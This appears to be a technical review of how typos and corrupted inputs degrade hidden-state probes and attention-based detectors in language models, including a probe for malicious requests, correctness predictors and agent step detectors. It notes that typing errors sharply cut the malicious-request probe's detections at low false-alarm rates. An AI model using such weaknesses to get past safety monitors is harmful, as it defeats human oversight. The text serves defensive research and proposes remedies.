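If a hidden-state vector of length R turns by 50 degrees and keeps its length, it moves by about 0.85R. A linear probe's score changes by w · (x′ − x), where x and x′ are the vectors before and after the corruption, so the effect depends on how much of the shift lies along the probe's direction w. Some of the turn is expected, because the corruption replaces the token with a different one.

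The effect of a typo is also local. About ten tokens after the typo, the hidden state's rotation was below 15% of its original size. In a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a typo ten tokens before the end of the user's message rotated the hidden state at the end by 4.7 degrees, compared with a difference of 34.6 degrees between two unrelated prompts at the same position.

This may be partly because models repair misspelled words. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) identifies neurons and attention heads that help do this, some using nearby text and others the wider context.

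In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a more extreme case by feeding three models text split into single characters. In the best layer, the hidden states contained recognisable traces of 51 to 97% of the original tokens. Removing these traces from early layers clearly lowered accuracy, so the models seem to rely on the rebuilt words. But the amount of recovery didn't predict which model would lose the least accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B recovered 51 to 55% of the tokens and lost 2 to 9 points of accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered 56 to 71% and lost 31 to 36 points.

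### Reading one position or many

Because the disturbance is local, it can badly affect a probe that reads a single token. David and colleagues tested this with a probe that detects malicious requests from Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state at the end of the user's message. When the messages contained ordinary typing errors, the probe's AUROC hardly changed, but the share of malicious requests it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell many times more. Most of this loss didn't show up in AUROC because AUROC averages over all thresholds.

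A more complex classifier reading the same token did no better, so the weakness came from reading that position. Pooling over several tokens almost removed the problem when the corruption was local. If a probe averages 16 hidden states and only one shifts, the average moves by a sixteenth of that shift.

Pooling helped less when errors were spread through the whole message, because the pool included few undisturbed positions. One probe that averaged over the entire message lost even more detections than the single-token probe. Probes that learned which positions to weight, or that used the highest-scoring ones, also lost detections, but fewer.

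David and colleagues also tried two remedies that keep the single-token design. Training on prompts with typing errors recovered about 70% of the lost detections. Adding a short fixed text after the message and reading the hidden state at the end of that text recovered about 95%, since the effect of nearby errors had largely faded by then. They tested the second remedy only on local damage.

Detectors often average attention features over a whole answer, while many hidden-state probes use the hidden state at only one token. If an attention detector holds up better on corrupted prompts, the averaging may be the reason. A fair test would pool both kinds of features over the same tokens.

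### Predicting failure from a corrupted prompt

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a corrupted prompt correctly. They tested five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on science questions, common-sense questions and questions about a supplied passage. To corrupt the prompts, they deleted words, replaced them with words such as "the" and "of", scrambled the letters within words (“George wnats to wram his hndas”), or inserted irrelevant sentences. They left the answer options, and the correct answer in the passage, intact.

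Garg and Beck used activation patching to locate the repair, copying hidden states from the clean prompt into the run on the corrupted one. In early layers, patching the corrupted tokens changed the model's preference for the right answer most. In later layers, once information about the corruption had spread to other tokens, patching those tokens had more effect, especially the last one, from which the model predicts its answer.

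A linear probe detected corrupted prompts almost perfectly. On the science questions, it averaged 0.95 to 0.97 after the first layer, depending on the model, and reached about 0.99 or higher in later layers.

Predicting failure was harder. A probe on the last prompt token's hidden state after the first layer had a mean AUROC of 0.78, and the averages for individual models ranged from 0.75 to 0.80. Flagging the riskiest 10% of prompts caught 16 to 33% of all failures, compared with 10% for random flagging. Between 58 and 77% of the flagged prompts led to wrong answers. An operator could use these flags to ask for a cleaner prompt before the model writes anything.

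The probe's 0.78 may partly reflect how badly each prompt was damaged. Garg and Beck combined corruption rates from 10 to 100%, and models fail more often at higher rates, so a probe could do well by estimating the rate. They controlled for this in small attention-only models trained on number sequences. Within a single corruption rate, the similarity between the corrupted and clean hidden states predicted success with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.95. However, measuring similarity requires the clean prompt, which isn't available in real use, and it worked less well in the five language models.

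Two other details could raise the score. The label seems to count any wrong answer as a failure, including answers the model would have gotten wrong with a clean prompt, so the probe may partly be detecting hard questions. The cross-validation also doesn't appear to keep all versions of a question together, so the probe could have been trained on one corrupted version and tested on another. The hidden states clearly contain evidence of corruption, but there is weaker evidence that they predict how it affects the answer.

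### Whether the probe or the model has failed

*Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026), which studies models that generate text by gradual refinement, distinguishes between failing to represent a corrupted token and failing to suppress its effect on the output. Garg and Beck's probes detect corruption almost perfectly, which makes the first failure less likely in their models. However, a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information.

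A probe's score may also change because the model's text changed. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, separated this cause from instability in the probe itself by changing only the batch size and number format used to run three models, which introduces small rounding differences. When the probes read the same prompt, 0.076% of their verdicts changed. When they read generated text, at most 0.15% of verdicts changed if the words matched, but 12.9% changed if rounding had led the model to write different words. The probes were therefore stable when the text stayed the same. Rounding is a much smaller disturbance than a typo, so this doesn't show that probes are equally stable on misspelled prompts.

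In David and colleagues' experiments, the right verdict depended on the user's intent, so it stayed the same when the prompt was corrupted. A language model compared 594 pairs of responses to clean and corrupted prompts. It judged that the tested model had understood the request the same way in 94.6% of pairs, but that the responses were equivalent in only 76.6%. Such data would be harder for a correctness probe, because some of the changed responses may have gone from right to wrong.

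Haller and colleagues partly address this by repeating their MMLU test on only the questions Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly. AUROC declined at least as steeply as on the full set. For the small network, the slopes were −0.67 on this subset and −0.53 on the full set. But they selected the questions by the model's answers to the original versions and didn't check whether the model could still answer the altered ones.

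Their P(True) results suggest that the model's own judgment often got worse too. On True-False, Llama-3.1-8B's slope was −0.64 for P(True) and −0.43 for the small network. Both slopes use the same perplexities, so the uncertain units don't affect this comparison. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the small network had the steeper slope, at −1.53 compared with −0.37 for P(True), which looks more like a failure of that network or of the layers it read.

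A clearer test would relabel the model's answers after the corruption and score the probe against the new labels. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly, and typos then make 20 of the answers wrong. If the probe newly flags exactly those 20, a fifth of its predictions have changed but all 100 are correct, whereas a probe that flags none of them looks perfectly stable while missing every error.

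## Attention features when the input is corrupted

Typing errors in a prompt change the attention map before the model generates any text, because they change how the prompt divides into tokens. A common word such as "problem" is usually one token, but "porblem" has no token of its own, so the tokenizer splits it into several unusual pieces, each with its own column in the map.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, measured where attention goes when the input is corrupted. They altered questions by replacing letters with neighbours on the keyboard, swapping adjacent letters, or inserting filler words such as "um". They used four benchmarks: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (physical common sense), HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) and GSM8K (school maths).

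### Where the attention goes

Their measure is the diversion ratio:

diversion ratio = attention on tokens from damaged words / attention on all tokens

The table gives its average over all layers that have attention maps, by the share of words damaged:

| Model | Wrong key: 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | Swapped letters: 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.046 | 0.077 | 0.118 | 0.144 | 0.061 | 0.101 | 0.148 | 0.172 |
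| Mistral-7B | 0.058 | 0.096 | 0.146 | 0.176 | 0.075 | 0.122 | 0.181 | 0.211 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.090 | 0.146 | 0.215 | 0.256 | 0.118 | 0.186 | 0.263 | 0.299 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.146 | 0.241 | 0.367 | 0.448 | 0.190 | 0.307 | 0.451 | 0.527 |

With filler words, the ratio stayed below 0.025. Accuracy also fell less with filler than with wrong-key typos or swapped letters. With 10% of words affected, Qwen3.5-9B's score on GSM8K fell from 84.5% to 84.0% with filler, 70.6% with wrong-key typos, and 56.9% with swapped letters.

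The ratio overstates the diversion, because the damaged words would have gotten some attention anyway. In a check for a later experiment, with letters swapped in 10% of words, the fragments got 0.121 of the attention, while the same words in the clean prompt got 0.079. So about two-thirds of that ratio was attention the words got even when undamaged. Splitting a word also raises its share mechanically, since three pieces with equal weights together get three times as much attention as one piece with that weight.

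Zhu and colleagues report that fragments of damaged words receive a disproportionate share of attention, often larger than their share of the tokens. This is hard to see in Llama-3.1-8B, which gives damaged words at most 17% of its attention when 30% of the words are damaged. A strong attention sink at the start of the prompt may explain this by leaving less attention for everything else. Qwen3.5-9B has the highest ratios, but some of its layers use linear attention and have no attention map, so its average covers only the remaining layers.

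Diversion also differs greatly between layers and prompts, which the averages don't show. In Llama-3.1-8B, it peaks in layers 11 to 15 and again in the last three. On one maths problem, typos lengthened the prompt from 48 to 63 tokens. The fragments received 67% of the attention in layers 12 to 15, and the model answered 4 instead of 14.

To separate the effect of fragmentation from that of length, Zhu and colleagues also padded 500 GSM8K problems with neutral words until they were as long as the misspelled versions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.4% on the clean problems, 66.2% with padding, 64.2% with wrong-key typos and 68.2% with swapped letters. These gaps are too small and inconsistent to show much. The main results, with 10% of words affected, are better evidence. The same model fell from 69.8% to 51.8% with wrong-key typos and 42.0% with swapped letters, but scored 70.9% with filler. The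 paper doesn't explain why the same kinds of typos lowered accuracy so much less in the controlled test.

### Diversion is a poor guide to harm

A model that diverts more attention doesn't reliably get more answers wrong. Llama-3.1-8B diverts less attention on GSM8K than on BoolQ, but swapping letters in the input lowers its accuracy by 28 points on GSM8K and 8 on BoolQ.

Zhu and colleagues studied 237 cases in which a model had solved a clean GSM8K problem and was then given a version with swapped letters. The model answered 77% of the problems incorrectly when the swaps affected a number, compared with 33% otherwise. In a regression that controlled for whether a number was affected, the diversion ratio added no significant information (p = 0.65), although a sample of 237 could easily be too small to detect a modest effect. In a larger set of 4,160 cases, higher diversion was associated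 with more failures, but damage rates in that set ranged from 5% to 30%, and heavier damage increases both diversion and failures.

In a further experiment, the researchers took maths problems containing an irrelevant sentence and added typos to either that sentence or an equally long relevant part. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points when the typos were in the relevant part and by 2.5 when they were in the irrelevant sentence, though attention went to the misspelled fragments in both cases.

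Numbers are a special problem because a damaged number is often still valid. If swapping two digits turns "24 tickets" into "42 tickets", the prompt contains no strange fragment to attract attention, and the model may correctly solve the altered problem. Its answer is then grounded in the prompt it received but wrong by the original answer key, and no feature of the attention map could be expected to reveal the error.

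### Restoring attention, content or both

Typos change both the content of a model's input and how the model distributes attention across it. Zhu and colleagues tried to separate these two effects by restoring one at a time, using 100 GSM8K problems per model with letters swapped in 10% of the words.

To restore attention, they ran the clean prompt and recorded every head's scores before the softmax. They then aligned the two prompts token by token and used the clean scores in the run on the damaged one. If one clean token with score s corresponds to K fragments, giving each fragment the full score would multiply the word's weight by K. They therefore subtracted ln K from each copy:

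K × exp(s − ln K) = exp(s)

Together the fragments then count as much as the original token. To restore content, the researchers replaced each fragment's embedding, the vector with which a token enters the first layer, with that of the matching clean token. The result is the share of the lost accuracy that comes back:

recovery = (accuracy after restoring − damaged accuracy) / (clean accuracy − damaged accuracy)

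The table gives recovery in percent, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Restored | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −41 (−88 to −8) | −25 (−87 to 10) | −59 (−164 to −3) | −164 (−625 to −64) |
| Content only | 56 (24 to 88) | 25 (−8 to 56) | −27 (−100 to 15) | 21 (−100 to 83) |
| Both | 71 (41 to 103) | 54 (17 to 94) | 45 (9 to 79) | −50 (−300 to 18) |
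| Accuracy lost to typos, points | 34 | 24 | 22 | 14 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring clean attention while the content stayed damaged lowered accuracy by a further 14 points, while restoring both attention and content recovered 24 of the 34 points lost. Restoring attention alone did significant harm in three of the four models, and restoring both helped significantly in three. In every model, the effect of restoring both exceeded the sum of the separate effects. Zhu and colleagues conclude that attending to the right place is useless or harmful when the content there is wrong.

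Some of the harm may come from the procedure itself, because the model would never combine clean scores with damaged vectors on its own. Wiegreffe and Pinter raised the same objection to altered attention weights in 2019. Restoring both the scores and the vectors should nearly recreate the clean run, but it recovered at most 71% of the loss, while supplying the original tokens recovered all of it. This is partly because the restored prompt keeps its damaged length, so a word split into three fragments becomes three copies of the whole word.

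The content-only condition may have repaired some of the attention as well as the embeddings. The protocol doesn't mention holding the damaged attention fixed, so the model may have recomputed its attention from the repaired embeddings.

Reducing attention to the fragments doesn't help either. When the researchers weakened attention to tokens with unusual hidden states, accuracy on GSM8K fell by up to 31 points. They infer that the model needs the fragments to work out the intended word. But attention sinks often have unusual hidden states too, so the intervention may have disrupted those instead.

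### Heads that respond to misspelled words

If models rebuild misspelled words, some attention heads should behave differently when the input contains a misspelling. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* describes a search for these "typo heads" in ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt gave a definition, such as "a young swan", and the model had to supply the word, "cygnet". The researchers inserted a random letter or digit into an important word, turning "young" into "youneg". They also split the correctly spelled word into the same number of tokens ("y" and "oung"), to separate the effect of the misspelling from that of the extra token.

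The researchers scored each row of a head's attention map as one minus its outgoing entropy, a feature used in Ogasa and Arase's detector, so a higher score means more concentrated attention. The search therefore also tests how that feature responds to typos. A head's typo response is its score on the misspelled prompt minus the higher of its scores on the other two prompts. The average response was between −0.003 and −0.005 with one typo, and between −0.022 and −0.040 with sixteen. They take the negative values to mean that heads fix typos by spreading their attention over the wider context.

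Subtracting the higher of two scores tends to produce negative values even without any such effect. If a head's three scores differed only by chance, the misspelled prompt would score below the higher of the other two in two cases out of three. Increasing the number of typos from one to sixteen doesn't show whether the effect is real, because the two comparison prompts then also differ more from each other.

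The next test was to switch off the 1.5% of heads with the strongest response. These are the shares of misspelled prompts that some of the models answered correctly:

| Model | All heads active | Random heads off | Typo heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
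| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

In the two larger Gemma models, switching off random heads did more harm than switching off typo heads. In Qwen2.5-3B, switching off the typo heads did far more harm, but it also cut accuracy on clean prompts from 1.00 to 0.46, so their function isn't specific to typos. The researchers ran each experiment once, so the comparison can be misleading if the random heads happen to include an essential one.

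They also acknowledge that their method can't tell a head that repairs typos from one that typos disrupt. In Gemma 2 9B, they judged that typos had disrupted one typo head, which normally marks sentence boundaries. Another seemed to help by linking words with similar meanings. Most typo heads also attended strongly to the marker that begins the text, the usual attention sink.

### What each feature can register

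Zhu and colleagues measured how typos divert attention but didn't test any detector, so the effect of typos on most attention detectors has to be inferred. The formulas show which changes can affect each feature.

The lookback ratio adds up all the weight on the context before comparing it with the weight on the answer. If a misspelled word takes weight from another part of the context, that sum stays the same. The ratio then changes only because the extra fragments make the context longer. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its weight on a context of 100 tokens and 0.2 on ten generated tokens:

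before: (0.8 / 100) / (0.8 / 100 + 0.2 / 10) = 0.286

If typos lengthen the context to 110 tokens and the head still gives it 0.8 in total:

after: (0.8 / 110) / (0.8 / 110 + 0.2 / 10) = 0.267

The result is the same whether the fragments receive none of the 0.8 or nearly all of it. If the model now attends to a fragment instead of the year a bridge opened, and generates a made-up year as a result, the ratio hardly changes. A detector built on the ratio would look robust to typos because the ratio doesn't measure this shift in attention, even when the shift causes the error.

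This holds only if the context's total share stays fixed. If the fragments also drew 0.05 from the generated tokens, the context's share would be 0.85 and the ratio would rise to 0.340. If the probe gives that head a positive weight, the answer would then look better supported, even though the extra attention went to damaged text. The diversion ratio doesn't distinguish these cases, because it measures how much attention the fragments get but not where that attention came from.

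The lookback ratio stays steady when attention moves within the prompt because it covers the whole prompt, which Matys and colleagues saw as a weakness. Their method, AggTruth, sums attention to the passage only, so the sum should fall if typos in the question draw attention away from the passage. Typos in the passage could leave the sum unchanged, though AggTruth's entropy version might detect them.

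An invented row of attention weights for the first token of an answer shows how other features compare. The row covers four prompt tokens and the answer token itself. The link length, as in TOHA, is 1 minus the largest weight on any prompt token.

| | First token | Damaged word | Two other prompt tokens | Answer token | Lookback ratio | Entropy | Link to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
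| Before the typo | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 each | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.36 | 0.50 |
| Some weight moves | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 each | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.70 |
| Weights trade places | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 each | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.36 | 0.50 |

Moving some of the attention weight from the first token to the damaged word changes the entropy and the link length but not the lookback ratio. Swapping the two tokens' weights changes none of the three, because entropy depends on the sizes of the weights and not on which tokens they belong to.

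Sink scores are column means, so if later tokens followed the same pattern, the damaged word's score would rise and the first token's would fall in both cases. But SinkProbe keeps only the largest scores, so it could miss some changes in which token is the sink. Features based on a token's attention to itself, such as AttentionScore, would change only if the fragments took weight from that self-attention.

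Harmless typos also divert attention, so entropy and sink scores may change even when the answer is still right, and a probe trained on clean text could raise false alarms. In a separate test by Zhu and colleagues with Llama-3.3-70B, scanning errors in 20% of words fragmented the text more than swapped letters in 10% of words did, yet accuracy stayed at 91% on BoolQ and 93% on GSM8K. If those fragments also draw attention, which the researchers didn't measure, a detector sensitive to diverted attention would flag many correct answers.

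### Damaged steps in an agent's history

Checking these inferences would require running attention features and hidden-state probes on the same corrupted prompts. No one seems to have done this for typos or noisy retrieved passages, but *PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) does it for errors in an agent's earlier steps. The agent solves tasks by calling software tools, and a detector judges whether its latest step is correct.

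The researchers took tool-use records from two benchmarks, GTA and ToolBench, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite one earlier step to contain a plausible mistake. The mistake could be faulty reasoning, a wrong tool call, a misread result or reliance on outdated information. They left everything else unchanged, including the final step. They then ran both versions through Qwen2.5-7B and used logistic regressions trained only on clean records to evaluate the final step.

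The attention probe used four numbers per head in the last layer: the largest weight, the spread of the weights, the share on earlier text and the share on the current step. The hidden-state probes used either the last layer or the last four. They had higher AUROCs than the attention probe on clean histories, but their AUROCs fell significantly on damaged ones, while the attention probe's fell less. Averaging the hidden states over the whole step didn't prevent the drop, so the cause can't only be that the probes read a single token, which David and colleagues found to be a weakness of probes on misspelled prompts.

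Kim and colleagues suggest that hidden states encode whether a step fits the history, and that fit no longer matches correctness when the history is wrong. A simpler explanation is that the probes were not trained on damaged histories. Training a hidden-state probe on both intact and damaged histories would help distinguish these explanations.

The design also favours features that don't respond to the damage. The final step and its label are the same in both versions, so a detector that didn't use the history at all would show no drop. The lookback ratio doesn't register shifts of attention within the context, which would help it here but would be a weakness if the damage had made the model's next step wrong. The experiment tests whether a detector still works after an earlier error, but not whether it can detect a new error caused by the earlier one.

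A second test tried to separate fit from correctness by comparing wrong steps that read smoothly with correct steps that contradict a damaged history. The hidden-state probes scored at or below chance, and the attention probe scored well above it. But the wrong steps follow damaged histories according to the paper's main text and clean ones according to its appendix. If the appendix is right, a probe could score well just by detecting the damage, because only the correct steps follow damaged histories.

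The overall results for single steps show a much smaller difference. These are AUROCs, averaged over three runs:

| Detector | GTA | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, last token | 0.897 | 0.765 |
| Hidden state, average over the step | 0.885 | 0.737 |
| Four attention numbers per head, all layers | 0.903 | 0.777 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.875 | 0.730 |
| Attention entropy | 0.882 | 0.756 |
| Hidden states and attention together | 0.898 | 0.760 |

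On ToolBench, the hidden-state probe on the last four layers scored 0.782, slightly above the best attention probe. The lookback ratios scored lower than the last-token probe on both benchmarks. The paper doesn't specify how many of the steps follow damaged histories, so the scores can't show how much the damage lowered each detector's performance. The test sets are also small, with 46 clean records for GTA and 200 for ToolBench, each with a damaged counterpart.

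Kim and colleagues also grouped accuracy by how far back the damaged step was. On ToolBench, the hidden-state probes' accuracy fell from about 0.85 to 0.90 when the damage was in the previous step to between 0.60 and 0.68 when it was at least seven steps back. The attention probes' accuracy declined more gradually. The seven-step figures are imprecise, though, because they come from few records. No record had more than eight turns, so an error seven steps back must be in the first turn of an eight-turn record. Even if all 200 test records had eight turns, only about 29 would have a damaged first turn, so an accuracy of 0.65 would have a standard error of about 0.09.

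The paper's own detector, PAIR, passes the hidden-state probe's score and the attention features from all layers to a second logistic regression, trained on both clean and damaged histories. It scored 0.813 on ToolBench, the highest of the detectors. Its training on damaged histories may explain part of that lead.

With only one attention number per head, the second regression reached 0.822 on ToolBench, whether that number was the share on earlier text or the share on the current step. With all four numbers, it reached 0.824. The tie between the two shares is expected because they add up to one and so contain the same information. Like the lookback ratio, they don't change when attention moves from one part of the history to another.

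The researchers then trained the agent by reinforcement learning, with each detector's score as a reward for every step. This is a more natural test of damaged histories because an agent in training makes its own mistakes. On GTA, the agent's success rate was 21.5% with the last-layer attention probe, 13.7% with the last-token hidden-state probe and 18.5% with a reward based only on the final result. On ToolBench, the hidden-state probe did better than the attention probe, at 38.4% against 34.7%, and the final result alone gave 38.8%. The standard deviations over three runs were between 3 and 6 points, so the ranking is uncertain on both benchmarks.
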